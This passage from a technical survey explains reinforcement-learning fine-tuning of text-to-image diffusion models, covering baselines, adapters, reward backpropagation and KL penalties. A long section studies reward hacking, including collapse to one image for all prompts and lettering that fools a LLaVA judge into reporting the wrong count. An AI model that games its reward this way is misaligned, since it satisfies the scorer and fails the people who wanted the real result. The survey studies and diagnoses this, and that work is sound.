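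Flow-DPPO (Ping et al., 2026) replaces clipping with a test based on the KL divergence between the old and new steps. Ping and colleagues objected to clipping because a single ratio depends more on the random draw than on how far the model has moved. The trainer can compute the divergence exactly because both steps are Gaussians with the same spread. The open-source training library verl-omni uses a threshold of 1e-5, but keeps updates above it active if they bring a step back towards the old model. The rest of the loop is unchanged.

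None of these limits prevents reward hacking by itself. They restrict how far the model moves from the one that generated the current batch, but the trainer replaces that earlier model at every iteration. Over nearly 200 iterations, small changes can add up to a large departure from the pretrained model.

### Choosing a baseline

DDPO's running averages require very little computation, but they work well only if each prompt comes up often. With 45 prompts and 256 images per iteration, each prompt appears between five and six times on average. With 398 prompts, each appears less than once per iteration on average, so its running average uses images from earlier and usually worse versions of the model. With tens of thousands of prompts, most would never appear often enough to produce a useful average.

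Fan and colleagues instead trained a second network, a value function, to predict the final reward from the prompt and the current noisy image x_t. Subtracting this prediction from the reward corrects for prompt difficulty and also for how well the trajectory is already going. If x_t is already heading for a good picture, the value function predicts a high reward, and the next step gets credit only for the difference between the final reward and that prediction. On the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding the value function raised the ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51, while the aesthetic score stayed about the same (5.57 and 5.60). They saw similar gains when training on many prompts at once. The comparison seems to have been with no baseline at all, so subtracting a simple average reward might have produced part of the gain.

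GRPO does not need the second network. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues generate 24 images for the same prompt, subtract the group's mean reward from each image's reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. The baseline is always up to date and no prompt has to appear twice, which suits their set of 20,000 text-rendering prompts. But each prompt requires 24 images, so a batch of a given size covers fewer prompts.

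Group comparison has a blind spot. If all 24 images fail equally, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Rewards with partial credit make this less likely. For counting tasks, Liu and colleagues used

r = 1 − |objects generated − objects requested| / objects requested

so that three giraffes earn 0.75 when the prompt asks for four. For text, they subtracted from 1 the number of single-character edits needed to correct the rendered words, as a fraction of the requested text's length, with a minimum reward of zero.

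Dividing by the standard deviation, as both DDPO and GRPO do, also changes what the model optimises. A prompt whose images all score between 5.99 and 6.01 gets advantages as large as one whose images range from 4 to 8. If such small differences are mostly quirks of the reward model, training amplifies those quirks.

The stepwise methods from 2026, such as that of Savani and colleagues, change how the reward is divided and can use the rest of the training loop unchanged.

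### Guidance during training

The sampler mixes a prompted and an unprompted noise estimate into a guided estimate, so whoever runs the training has to choose which estimate to train. Black and colleagues used the guided estimate in both sampling and updates, and trained the network through the mixture.

There is a strong argument for computing the log-probabilities in a policy gradient from the guided mean. The images were sampled from Gaussians centred on that mean, so a log-probability computed from any other mean belongs to a different sampler, and the importance ratios would not start at 1.

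Black and colleagues' evidence comes from reward-weighted regression (RWR), where the choice is less obvious. When they trained only the prompted estimate, results were fine after one round but then deteriorated rapidly. They suspect that each update leaves the guidance weight miscalibrated, which spoils the images for the next round. Training the guided estimate solved the problem but requires running the network twice for every step.

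The finding may not extend to other methods. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), who trained diffusion models with a different method, tested the one that Xu and colleagues had built around ImageReward, which leaves guidance out of training. Adding guidance made little difference, and they suggest that fine-tuning may compensate for its absence.

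### Adapters and shorter trajectories

Black and colleagues updated every weight in the denoising network and froze the text encoder and the image decoder. Fan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights too. For a layer with weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

h = W x + B A x

where A and B are small matrices (this A has nothing to do with the advantage) and are the only things that change. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank is 32, the adapter has 64,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

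Adapters mainly save memory. With them, Black's GPU version fine-tunes Stable Diffusion in less than 10 gigabytes. Switching the adapter off also recovers the pretrained model, so the trainer does not need a second copy to compute the KL penalty. Black and colleagues had to raise the learning rate from 1e-5 to 3e-4 for LoRA to match full fine-tuning. Flow-GRPO uses adapters of rank 32, but the whole run still occupied 24 A800 GPUs, largely because adapters do not reduce the work of generating images.

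Shorter trajectories reduce that work. Liu and colleagues trained with 10 denoising steps instead of 40, which sped up training more than fourfold on all three of their tasks without lowering the final reward. Using 5 steps gave no consistent further gain and sometimes slowed learning. They ran these comparisons without a KL penalty and judged them by the reward, so the results do not show that shorter trajectories preserve image quality as well as longer ones.

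### What DDPO achieved

Black and colleagues compared methods by the reward reached after a given number of scored images, reasoning that scoring is often the bottleneck. DDPO clearly beat RWR on compressibility, incompressibility and aesthetic quality. DDPO did slightly better with four updates per batch than with one, probably just because it made more updates.

DDPO collected 256 images at a time and RWR 10,000, so DDPO learned from fresher images, which complicates the comparison between them. Black and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap by giving RWR smaller, more frequent batches. That helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR never caught up. However, they kept the number of updates per batch fixed, so RWR reused images most in the smallest batches, which may be why those did badly. The test makes it unlikely that stale data explain the whole gap, but it does not show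 that the policy gradient is the cause.

They also compared DDPO with universal guidance, which leaves the model alone and uses the reward's gradient to steer each image as it is generated. The average aesthetic scores for 50 images of the prompt "wolf" were:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.95 | 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 | 0.05 |
| DDPO after 20,000 scored images | 6.63 | 0.03 |

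Universal guidance took almost two minutes per image on an A100 GPU, while the fine-tuned model took four seconds. DDPO needs its extra computation during training, so the better choice depends on how many images the user wants. The comparison also used only one prompt, so it is weak evidence for the size of the difference.

According to Clark and colleagues, the first published aesthetic results used a buggy implementation of the aesthetic reward, and Kevin Black reran the experiments for them. With the bug fixed, DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The bug is probably the one Black acknowledged in his plain-language account.

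The bug was in the scorer, so it affected the aesthetic curves and the pictures that came from them. The compressibility and LLaVA experiments don't use the aesthetic predictor and should be unaffected. DDPO itself worked correctly, maximising the slightly wrong score it received. The bug's effect is visible in how the paper describes the aesthetic model's pictures, which are stylised line drawings in an early version and artistic drawings in a later one. The paper does not specify which scorer produced the "wolf" figures, so the ranking there is safer to rely on than the exact scores.

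### Prompts outside the training list

Black and colleagues trained on a few dozen prompts and then tested the model on others. The aesthetic model improved almost as much on 38 new animals as on the animals it was trained on, and improved less on 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. The model trained with LLaVA's descriptions used prompts about 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. It also got better at new combinations, including a duck taking an exam.

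Transfer also helped within the training list. Black and colleagues point out that training on "a dolphin riding a bike" alone would probably have failed, because the pretrained model never generated one and so would have received no useful reward. Training on other animals riding bikes got the model started on this prompt. This is a practical reason to train on related prompts together, whereas DPOK mostly trained one model per prompt.

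Liu and colleagues report firmer numbers for the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on GenEval-style prompts with 60 kinds of object, and its overall score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training a model to draw two to four objects also raised its accuracy at drawing five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional layout rose from 0.285 to 0.545, but the score for textures fell slightly.

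An unwanted behavior that the model learns from the reward can also spread to prompts that nobody checked during training.

### Backpropagating through the reward

When the reward is a neural network, we can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score, but a policy gradient doesn't use this information. Clark and colleagues' method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), generates an image, computes the gradient of the reward with respect to its pixels, and backpropagates that gradient through the decoder and the denoising steps to the model's weights.

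Clark and colleagues had to deal with the two problems that Fan and Lee had warned about, memory use and exploding gradients. To save memory, DRaFT trains only adapters and stores just the input to each denoising step, then recomputes the rest when needed. The gradient did explode over long chains, and cutting the chain short worked better. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, and varied the number of final steps through which the gradient passed:

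| Denoising steps in the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

Using only the last step gave the most improvement for the computing time. This can change more than the finishing touches because the same adapter weights operate at every step. The pictures changed substantially only when Clark and colleagues applied the adapter for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps. They then made the one-step version about twice as efficient by adding fresh noise to each finished image, denoising it again and summing the gradients. This variant scored 0.354.

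Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised scores on the aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Their smaller runs took about an hour and a half on four of Google's chips. Truncation has a theoretical drawback, because the shortened gradient is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. In their measurements, the one-step gradient was nearly at right angles to gradients that covered more than 30 steps. But the long gradients also trained worse, so computing the gradient through the full chain had no advantage in practice.

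Backpropagation usually takes less compute when the reward is differentiable, but many rewards are not. JPEG file size changes in jumps, so Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and rewarded images that changed little when compressed and restored. This substitute for file size produces simple, compressible pictures. They could also train on an object detector's confidence scores, but a count of detected objects gives no gradient. LLaVA's written descriptions, human ratings and scores from someone else's web service also give no gradient. A policy gradient can use all of these signals unchanged.

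DRaFT is fast, but it is still prone to reward hacking. Clark and colleagues show that, with the aesthetic reward, its images improved at first and then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. They see an efficient optimiser as a quick way to expose the flaws in a reward.

### From DDPO to current methods

Flow-GRPO keeps most of DDPO's loop but uses a different sampler, a group baseline and shorter trajectories. Liu and colleagues used it to raise Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, above GPT-4o's 84%, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. With the same group size, Flow-GRPO also beat supervised fine-tuning, which trained on the best image in each group, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the best image over the worst. DPO with freshly generated images came second.

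*DanceGRPO* (2025), from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, appeared in the same month as Flow-GRPO and also combined group comparison with a random sampler. It covered diffusion and flow-matching models and extended the method to video. Unlike DDPO, it starts all samples for a prompt from the same initial noise, so differences in reward within a group can come only from the noise added during denoising, which is the part that the update reinforces. *DanceGRPO* reported that giving each sample its own starting noise led to reward hacking and unstable training in video generation.

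Methods that compute their loss from the finished image alone, such as Xue and colleagues' method, differ most from DDPO's training loop because they don't need stored trajectories or a random sampler.

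## How models exploit aesthetic, compressibility and other rewards

The training loop is much the same for every reward, so the reward largely determines how the images change. In long runs, the images drift towards whatever raises the score and lose qualities the reward doesn't measure.

### File size

Black and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on animal prompts and rewarded small JPEG files. The model dropped the backgrounds and smoothed what remained. Both changes shrink the file because JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the amount of each pattern, most coarsely for the fine ones, and stores the result. A block of grass or fur takes much more data than a block of plain wall, which takes almost none. Removing the meadow behind a horse therefore usually shrinks the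 file more than any change to the horse.

When the reward was for large files instead, the model added sharp edges and fine grain, which JPEG encodes inefficiently. Eventually it produced only high-frequency noise, with no recognisable animal. Clark and colleagues saw much the same when they backpropagated through their differentiable version of JPEG, so the policy gradient is not the cause. One of their overoptimised images shows an octopus with more than eight arms, presumably because the extra arms add edges.

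Both results are scored correctly, since a blank square has the smallest possible file size when the reward is for small files, and static has close to the largest when the reward is for large ones.

In a milder example, Clark and colleagues used the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and rewarded an object detector's total score for strawberries. The bowls filled with more and more strawberries as training went on, because a total has no natural stopping point.

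### Drawings instead of photographs

Black and colleagues used plain animal names as prompts when the reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor. The pretrained model produces naturalistic images for these prompts, but after DDPO fine-tuning it produced artistic drawings. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artwork, so images that look like art would be expected to score higher.

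Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the trainer wanted. One test is whether the people whose ratings trained the predictor would rate the drawing of a wolf above the photograph. If they would, the predictor is right, and the trainer got pictures that these people like but should have also required photographs. If they would not, the predictor is wrong about these pictures.

The early drift to drawings looks like the first case, though nobody seems to have run the test. The prompt "wolf" doesn't specify a photograph, and the raters gave artwork their highest marks. But the predictor scores Cortès above Picasso, so the drift is towards one small group's taste rather than art in general.

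The second case becomes more likely as the score rises above that of almost all human art, where few human ratings support it.

A change of style doesn't always come from the scorer. When Black and colleagues rewarded agreement between the prompt and LLaVA's description, nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not mention style. They offer two explanations. The pretraining data probably shows animals riding bikes or washing dishes more often in cartoons than in photographs, so a model that gets better at drawing these scenes also picks up their usual style. Or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case cartoons earn extra reward. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The aesthetic run is easier to interpret because the pretrained model could easily produce a naturalistic wolf.

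### One picture for 45 animals

Black and colleagues chose their example pictures from before the point where each model deteriorated. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained past that point. They ran DDPO on the aesthetic reward for 250 rounds of 512 images (128,000 in all), with the names of the same 45 animals as prompts. By the end, the model ignored the prompts and generated similar images for all of them.

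The reason is that the aesthetic predictor receives the image and nothing else. Without a penalty, the objective for each prompt c is

maximise over p: sum over x of p(x | c) r(x)

An average can't exceed its largest term, so the trainer's objective is highest when p collapses and puts all its probability on the image with the highest reward r. Because r does not depend on the prompt c, that image is the same for a wolf, an ant and a turkey.

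The form of the predictor makes the target even narrower. It is a linear function of the image's CLIP embedding, which the standard code first rescales to length 1:

r(x) = w · f(x) + b

Among vectors f of length 1, this is largest when f points in the same direction as w. That direction is the same for every prompt, so the reward pulls all the images towards a single point in CLIP's image embedding space. Different images can have nearly the same embedding, but they will have a lot in common.

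Clark and colleagues saw the same collapse with reward gradients and tried to prevent it with dropout, which switches off parts of the predictor at random. Even a dropout rate of 0.95 did not help. This is expected if the predictor is linear, because dropout then makes each gradient noisier but leaves its average direction unchanged.

Deng and colleagues ran the same test with their own method, PRDP, which trains the model to predict the difference in reward between two images from their trajectories and has a KL penalty built in. With a KL weight of 0.1, PRDP failed in the same way as DDPO and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With a weight of 10, the pictures still matched their prompts and the aesthetic score still rose well above the pretrained model's. They confirmed this with HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account and played no part in the training. (Their code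 averages the log-ratios over the denoising steps, so these weights are not comparable with those in other papers.)

### Wrong goals and wrong estimates

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal definition of reward hacking that covers all these cases. A proxy reward is hackable if some model that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the pretrained model. The definition is useful, but it groups together two failures that need different fixes.

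In the first case, the scorer accurately measures what the trainer specified, but the specification leaves out something the trainer wants. File size is the clearest example. It can be measured exactly, so a more accurate scorer would not help. The trainer has to add what is missing, either as another reward or as a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

In the second, the goal is sensible but the scorer estimates it badly for images unlike those it was trained on. Clark and colleagues deliberately produced an example by prompting for one animal, such as a mouse, and rewarding the model when an image classifier labelled the picture "cat". The resulting animals mostly kept their own shapes but took on cat-like textures. No person would call them cats, but the textures earned the reward because the classifier relies heavily on texture. A better scorer would help here, as would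 labelled examples of the failures.

A single run can have both problems. The late aesthetic scores are probably inflated, which is an estimation error. But collecting more ratings can't fix the loss of variety, which would remain even with a perfect aesthetic predictor, because beauty does not depend on the prompt and the reward is computed for one picture at a time. 45 identical masterpieces would score as well as 45 different ones.

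### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Black and colleagues also trained on prompts that asked for a given number of animals, again basing the reward on LLaVA's description of the image. The model learned to write the requested number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One picture shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

This worked because the reward depends on LLaVA's description rather than on the picture. If the lettering leads LLaVA to report six turtles, the picture gets the reward for six turtles. A description with the wrong number would differ from the prompt by only one word, so it may score only slightly lower on BERTScore, the language metric that compares the two. But dividing by each prompt's standard deviation can turn a small gap into a large advantage.

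Gabriel Goh and others described this weakness in CLIP in 2021 and called it a typographic attack. In their best-known example, a paper label reading "iPod" made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. LLaVA processes images with a CLIP network, which may be why it has the same weakness.

Training presumably uncovered LLaVA's weakness by chance, when a few early samples contained something like lettering and scored slightly better than the rest, so that such samples became more common. Stable Diffusion v1.4 is bad at both counting and spelling, but even misspelled lettering could raise the score. This is an estimation failure, because "six turtles in the picture" was a reasonable goal and LLaVA misjudged whether the picture met it.

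### Text and object rewards on newer models

The OCR and GenEval rewards look harder to fool than a taste model, but they leave almost the whole picture unscored.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on OCR and GenEval rewards, using GRPO with no KL penalty. Given an OCR prompt for a storefront with a word on it, the model wrote the word but produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurred backgrounds. Training on GenEval caused similar problems, as well as Gibbs artefacts (ripples next to sharp edges). Most held-out metrics fell in both runs, and the OCR run also made the model worse at GenEval.

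The blurring resembles what happened with compressible images but has a different cause. A reward for small files directly favors plain backgrounds, whereas an OCR reward doesn't score the background itself. The background can still degrade because blurring it may make lettering easier to read. Every update also changes weights that the model uses for the rest of the picture, and no reward corrects the side effects.

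*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports the same pattern with a different algorithm, which uses a learned value function and no classifier-free guidance. Training on GenEval alone produced the requested objects, but the backgrounds became simpler or vanished. The paper also found that hacking can begin very early in training and is typically more severe for checkable rewards such as GenEval than for preference models. That makes sense if how much of the picture a reward covers matters more than how accurately it scores that part, because preference models score images only roughly but their scores also reflect the background.

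Dividing by the group's standard deviation can worsen reward hacking by amplifying trivial differences in score. To test this, He and colleagues left out the division. The OCR score hardly changed, and the held-out scores fell less but still ended below the pretrained model's. Amplified noise is evidently only part of the problem.

### Preference models and colour

Rewards learned from human comparisons produce their own recognisable excesses. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards with the same animal prompts, each reward produced a different look. HPSv2 generally made the pictures more colourful and less photographic. In a larger run that combined HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic score, the model sometimes added rich detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The reward reflects a real preference, since people often choose the more detailed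 of two pictures, but the model applied it regardless of the prompt in these cases.

Liang and colleagues describe the later stages as a collapse into recurring styles, colours and visual templates. PickScore and HPS take the prompt into account, which prevents the complete collapse seen with the aesthetic predictor. An image of a wolf still has to look something like a wolf, but the same style can spread to every subject.

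Overoptimisation appeared more slowly with ImageReward in a test by Black and colleagues. They trained one model on four prompts without a KL penalty and tracked the LAION aesthetic score as a held-out metric. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score had dropped for "four wolves in the park", which they count as significant overoptimisation. They did not report the same for the other three prompts, and the pictures still looked good at 20,000 images. The aesthetic score has strong biases of its own, which makes it an imperfect check, but it was not used in training, so its fall is at least a reason to look more closely.

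### One model trained on several rewards

Most of these reports used different models, algorithms and training lengths, so the rewards are hard to compare. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model separately on several rewards and tracked eight existing metrics. The model, Janus-Pro, is autoregressive, which means it generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text. The study is therefore evidence about the rewards rather than about denoising.

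The experiments used one preference reward, HPS, and two rewards for agreement with the prompt: Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

Each reward mostly improved the metrics closest to it. On the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM raised the detector and ORM scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. None of the rewards consistently raised PickScore, the question-answering metric VQAScore or the general-purpose UnifiedReward. In the HPS run, the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

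The generated images were consistent with the quantitative results. Training with HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. Clark and colleagues had found the same with a diffusion model, so the bias probably comes from the reward. Training with the detector and ORM produced simple scenes of one or two objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier and more moderate, but the colours were still too strong. Hong and colleagues attribute this to training that still favoured gains in HPS.

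Their conclusion that these rewards degrade the pictures needs some qualification. They also had GPT-4o judge the trained models on a benchmark called WISE, for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The first two scores were:

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
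| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Every reward, including HPS, improved both realism and the aesthetic score of the small model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, HPS raised the aesthetic score but reduced realism considerably. This is probably because a weak model has many faults that a crude reward can detect, whereas a stronger model has fewer, so more of the remaining ways to raise the score are bad ones. If so, a reward that worked well on a weaker model may harm a stronger one. The combined reward also looks better in these scores than in the paper's description of the images, since it beat the untrained 7B model on both measures.

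GPT-4o is also a learned judge and may miss some of the same faults. Hong and colleagues found broken structure under every reward: bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers detect such faults, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same prompt, in which people had marked one image as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. A scorer gets one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie, so guessing would yield about 50%.

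| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, chance alone moves the score from random guessing by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, and MANIQA, a quality scorer, did slightly worse than that. In response, Hong and colleagues built their own artefact detector, which did better on these pairs.

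The accuracy column does not distinguish ties from wrong choices. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in most pairs, but when the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four. These models mostly fail to detect artefacts, so training on them does little to discourage broken limbs. The aesthetic predictor had no ties and scored the flawed image higher in 118 pairs, so it will often reward artefacts like these if they appear during training.

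In one of the published pairs, for a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.00, and the detector gave both 0.9. The two images may also differ in colour or composition, which could reasonably affect their scores. The test therefore shows that broken limbs often fail to outweigh whatever else the aesthetic predictor responds to, which is enough to cause problems in training, but it doesn't prove that the predictor rewards them.

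The test is also the part of the study that applies most directly to diffusion models, because a scorer gives the same image the same score whatever kind of model generated it. The Janus-Pro runs don't show how often a diffusion model would produce such artefacts under each reward.

### Warning signs in samples and curves

The reward curve is a poor way to detect reward hacking because it usually keeps rising while the images get worse. A more useful check is to generate images from the same prompts and random seeds at regular intervals during training, as Black and colleagues did for their illustrations. This makes it easy to see a background disappear or a photograph turn into a drawing.

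Evaluators also need to compare images from different prompts side by side. Any one image from Deng and colleagues' long run might have looked acceptable, and it was clear only from the whole set that the prompts no longer mattered. A few plain prompts, such as a request for a simple sketch, will show whether the highest-scoring style has spread too far.

Where to look for reward hacking depends on the scorer. If a vision-language model is the judge, unexpected lettering is suspicious. If the scorer is OCR or an object detector, faults are most likely to appear outside the text or objects, and small previews can hide noise and ripples that are obvious at full size. If it is a preference model, saturation is worth plotting because it is easy to compute and can rise too slowly for someone who sees the images every day to notice.

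He et al. measure loss of variety by generating a group of images for each prompt, representing each image as a vector with the vision network DINOv3, and averaging the cosine distance between all pairs. A falling average means the images are becoming more alike. This measures variety within a prompt, so detecting a collapse across prompts requires the same calculation on images for different prompts.

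Held-out metrics help most when they come from a different family than the training reward. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, the aesthetic score rose along with HPS, so someone checking only that score would have missed the problem that the object detector revealed. Separate curves for each prompt or type of prompt also help, because an average over Black and colleagues' four prompts could have hidden the problem with the wolves.

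Finally, the trainer should know what scores ordinary good pictures get. Few museum pieces have an aesthetic score above 7, so an average above 7 is a good reason to stop and look at the samples, though it doesn't prove hacking.

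## Adding a KL penalty toward the pretrained model

A KL penalty acts throughout a training run, whereas watching for warning signs lets a trainer stop a run that has already gone wrong. DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, shows how to compute such a penalty for a diffusion model.

### What the penalty should measure

Users only see the finished image, so the natural quantity to penalise is

KL(p_theta(x_0 | c) || p_pre(x_0 | c))

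Fan and colleagues contrast this with language models, where trainers penalise divergence over the whole sequence of tokens. Readers see every token of a text, but nobody looks at a diffusion model's intermediate images, so two models that produce the same final images through different intermediate ones are equally good.

This divergence depends on the probability of a finished image under each model, which nobody can compute. Like the policy gradient, DPOK's penalty uses the probabilities of single denoising steps instead, but this gives only an upper bound on the divergence.

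### From finished images to single steps

The derivation has two moves. The first replaces images with trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory is the log-probability of its final image plus the log-probability of the route, given that image. Averaging the difference between the two models gives

KL(trajectories) = KL(finished images) + average KL(routes to the same image)

The last term can't be negative, so the divergence between trajectories is at least as large as the divergence between images. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

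Suppose two routes lead to the same picture. The pretrained model takes each route half the time, and the fine-tuned model takes the first one nine times out of ten. The KL divergence between the models' trajectories is 0.37, as in the earlier example with photographs and drawings, but the divergence between their images is zero. A penalty on trajectories therefore discourages some harmless changes. Fan and colleagues don't estimate how much the trajectory divergence exceeds the image divergence in Stable Diffusion.

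The second move splits the trajectory into steps. Both models start from the same distribution of static and choose each step using only the current image, the step number and the prompt (the Markov property). The probability of a trajectory is then a product, the factor for x_T cancels, and the logarithm turns the rest into a sum:

KL(trajectories) = sum over t = 1, ..., T of E[KL_t]

where KL_t = KL(p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) || p_pre(x_(t-1) | x_t, c))

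The expectation is over images x_t that the fine-tuned model reaches. This second step is exact, so the bound is loose only because of the first step.

### The cost of one step

Each KL_t compares two Gaussians with the same spread. Write d for the difference between their means, mu_theta − mu_pre, and let the fine-tuned model draw x_(t-1) = mu_theta + sigma_t z. The log-ratio of the two probabilities is

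||d||² / (2 sigma_t²) + (z · d) / sigma_t

The second term averages to zero over the random draw z, which leaves

KL_t = ||mu_theta − mu_pre||² / (2 sigma_t²)

If sigma_t is 0.1 and fine-tuning has shifted the mean by 0.02, the step adds 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02 to the KL divergence. Fifty such steps add 1.0. For comparison, a model that kept a fixed 37% of the pretrained model's images and never produced the rest would also have a divergence of 1.0.

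The shift is the length of d over all 16,384 numbers in the compressed image. If every one of them moved by 0.02, a single step would add 328 to the divergence. Divergences in the hundreds or thousands are therefore easy to reach in image models and don't necessarily mean the pictures look different.

The KL penalty also depends on the sampler. Halving sigma_t quadruples the KL for the same shift in a step's mean, and with a deterministic sampler any shift would make the KL infinite. For flow-matching models, the trainer chooses how much of the old noise to replace with fresh noise at each step. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives how this choice affects the KL. For a step from noise level 0.6 to 0.5 and the same change in the network's output, its formula gives a KL 1.8 times as large when the sampler replaces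 all the noise as when it uses the mixture that minimises the KL.

The bound applies to the images users will see only if the means in the penalty are the ones the sampler uses, including any guidance. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this by running the fine-tuned model without guidance and penalising its distance from the pretrained model with guidance. With no reward, that penalty would teach the model to produce guided images without guidance, which saves running the network twice per step.

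Code often departs from the formula. *DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024), a study of speech generation, reports that DPOK's implementation measures the distance between the two models' noise estimates. The exact penalty would also multiply the squared distance by a factor that varies from step to step. Wu and colleagues, following Flow-GRPO, average the KL over all the numbers in the compressed image instead of summing it. They also average the log-probabilities in the policy gradient, which shrinks both parts of the update by roughly the same factor. Code that averaged one and summed the other would change their relative size by a factor of 16,384 for Stable Diffusion, so the same value of beta can weight the penalty very differently in two programs.

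### The objective and its gradient

Fan and colleagues maximise

E[alpha r(x_0, c) − beta × sum over t of KL_t]

where alpha is a weight on the reward. Only the ratio of alpha to beta affects which model is best. (In theory, that model's distribution is the pretrained one reweighted by exp(alpha r / beta).) To train the model, they follow

E[sum over t of (alpha r(x_0, c) grad log p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c) − beta grad KL_t)]

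The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second pulls each mean back toward the pretrained mean with a force of beta (mu_theta − mu_pre) / sigma_t², which is proportional to the distance between them.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, sigma was 0.5 and the average push from the reward was 0.7. If the push stayed at 0.7 and beta were 1, the mean would settle 0.175 above its pretrained value, because 0.175 / 0.5² = 0.7. Halving beta would double that distance.

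The pull toward the pretrained model requires one extra prediction from the pretrained network per step. It adds less noise than the reward term because its formula already averages over the random draw z.

### The missing part of the gradient

This isn't the full gradient of the objective. A change to an early step affects the images that later steps start from, and the two models may disagree more about some of those images than about others. The full gradient of the penalty therefore has a second term:

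E[sum over t of (KL_(t-1) + ... + KL_1) grad log p_theta(x_(t-1) | x_t, c)]

This term works like a negative reward that penalizes each step for all the divergence that comes after it. Fan and colleagues omit it because computing these sums is less efficient, and they write that the remaining term already works well. They report no comparison with the full gradient.

Suppose an early step can lead to a close-up or a landscape, and both earn the same reward. The later steps' total KL divergence from the pretrained model is 3.0 after a close-up and 0.5 after a landscape. The full gradient makes landscapes more likely. DPOK's gradient pulls the later steps of the close-up back towards the pretrained model but does not shift the early choice toward landscapes. DPOK also need not settle at the theoretical optimum, because the term its gradient omits is generally not zero there.

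*Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) derives the complete gradient for denoising. It defines the value of an intermediate image as the expected reward minus the expected penalty for divergence over the remaining steps, so the early step in the example would get the right signal.

The evidence on how much the omission matters comes from language models, where the same shortcut is common. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The divergence was high, and the full gradient reduced it faster than the best version that treated each token separately. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. That model stayed close to its starting point, and two different KL estimates gave about the same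 tradeoff between reward and divergence. This second comparison doesn't isolate the missing term, but it suggests that the details of the penalty matter less when the divergence is small.

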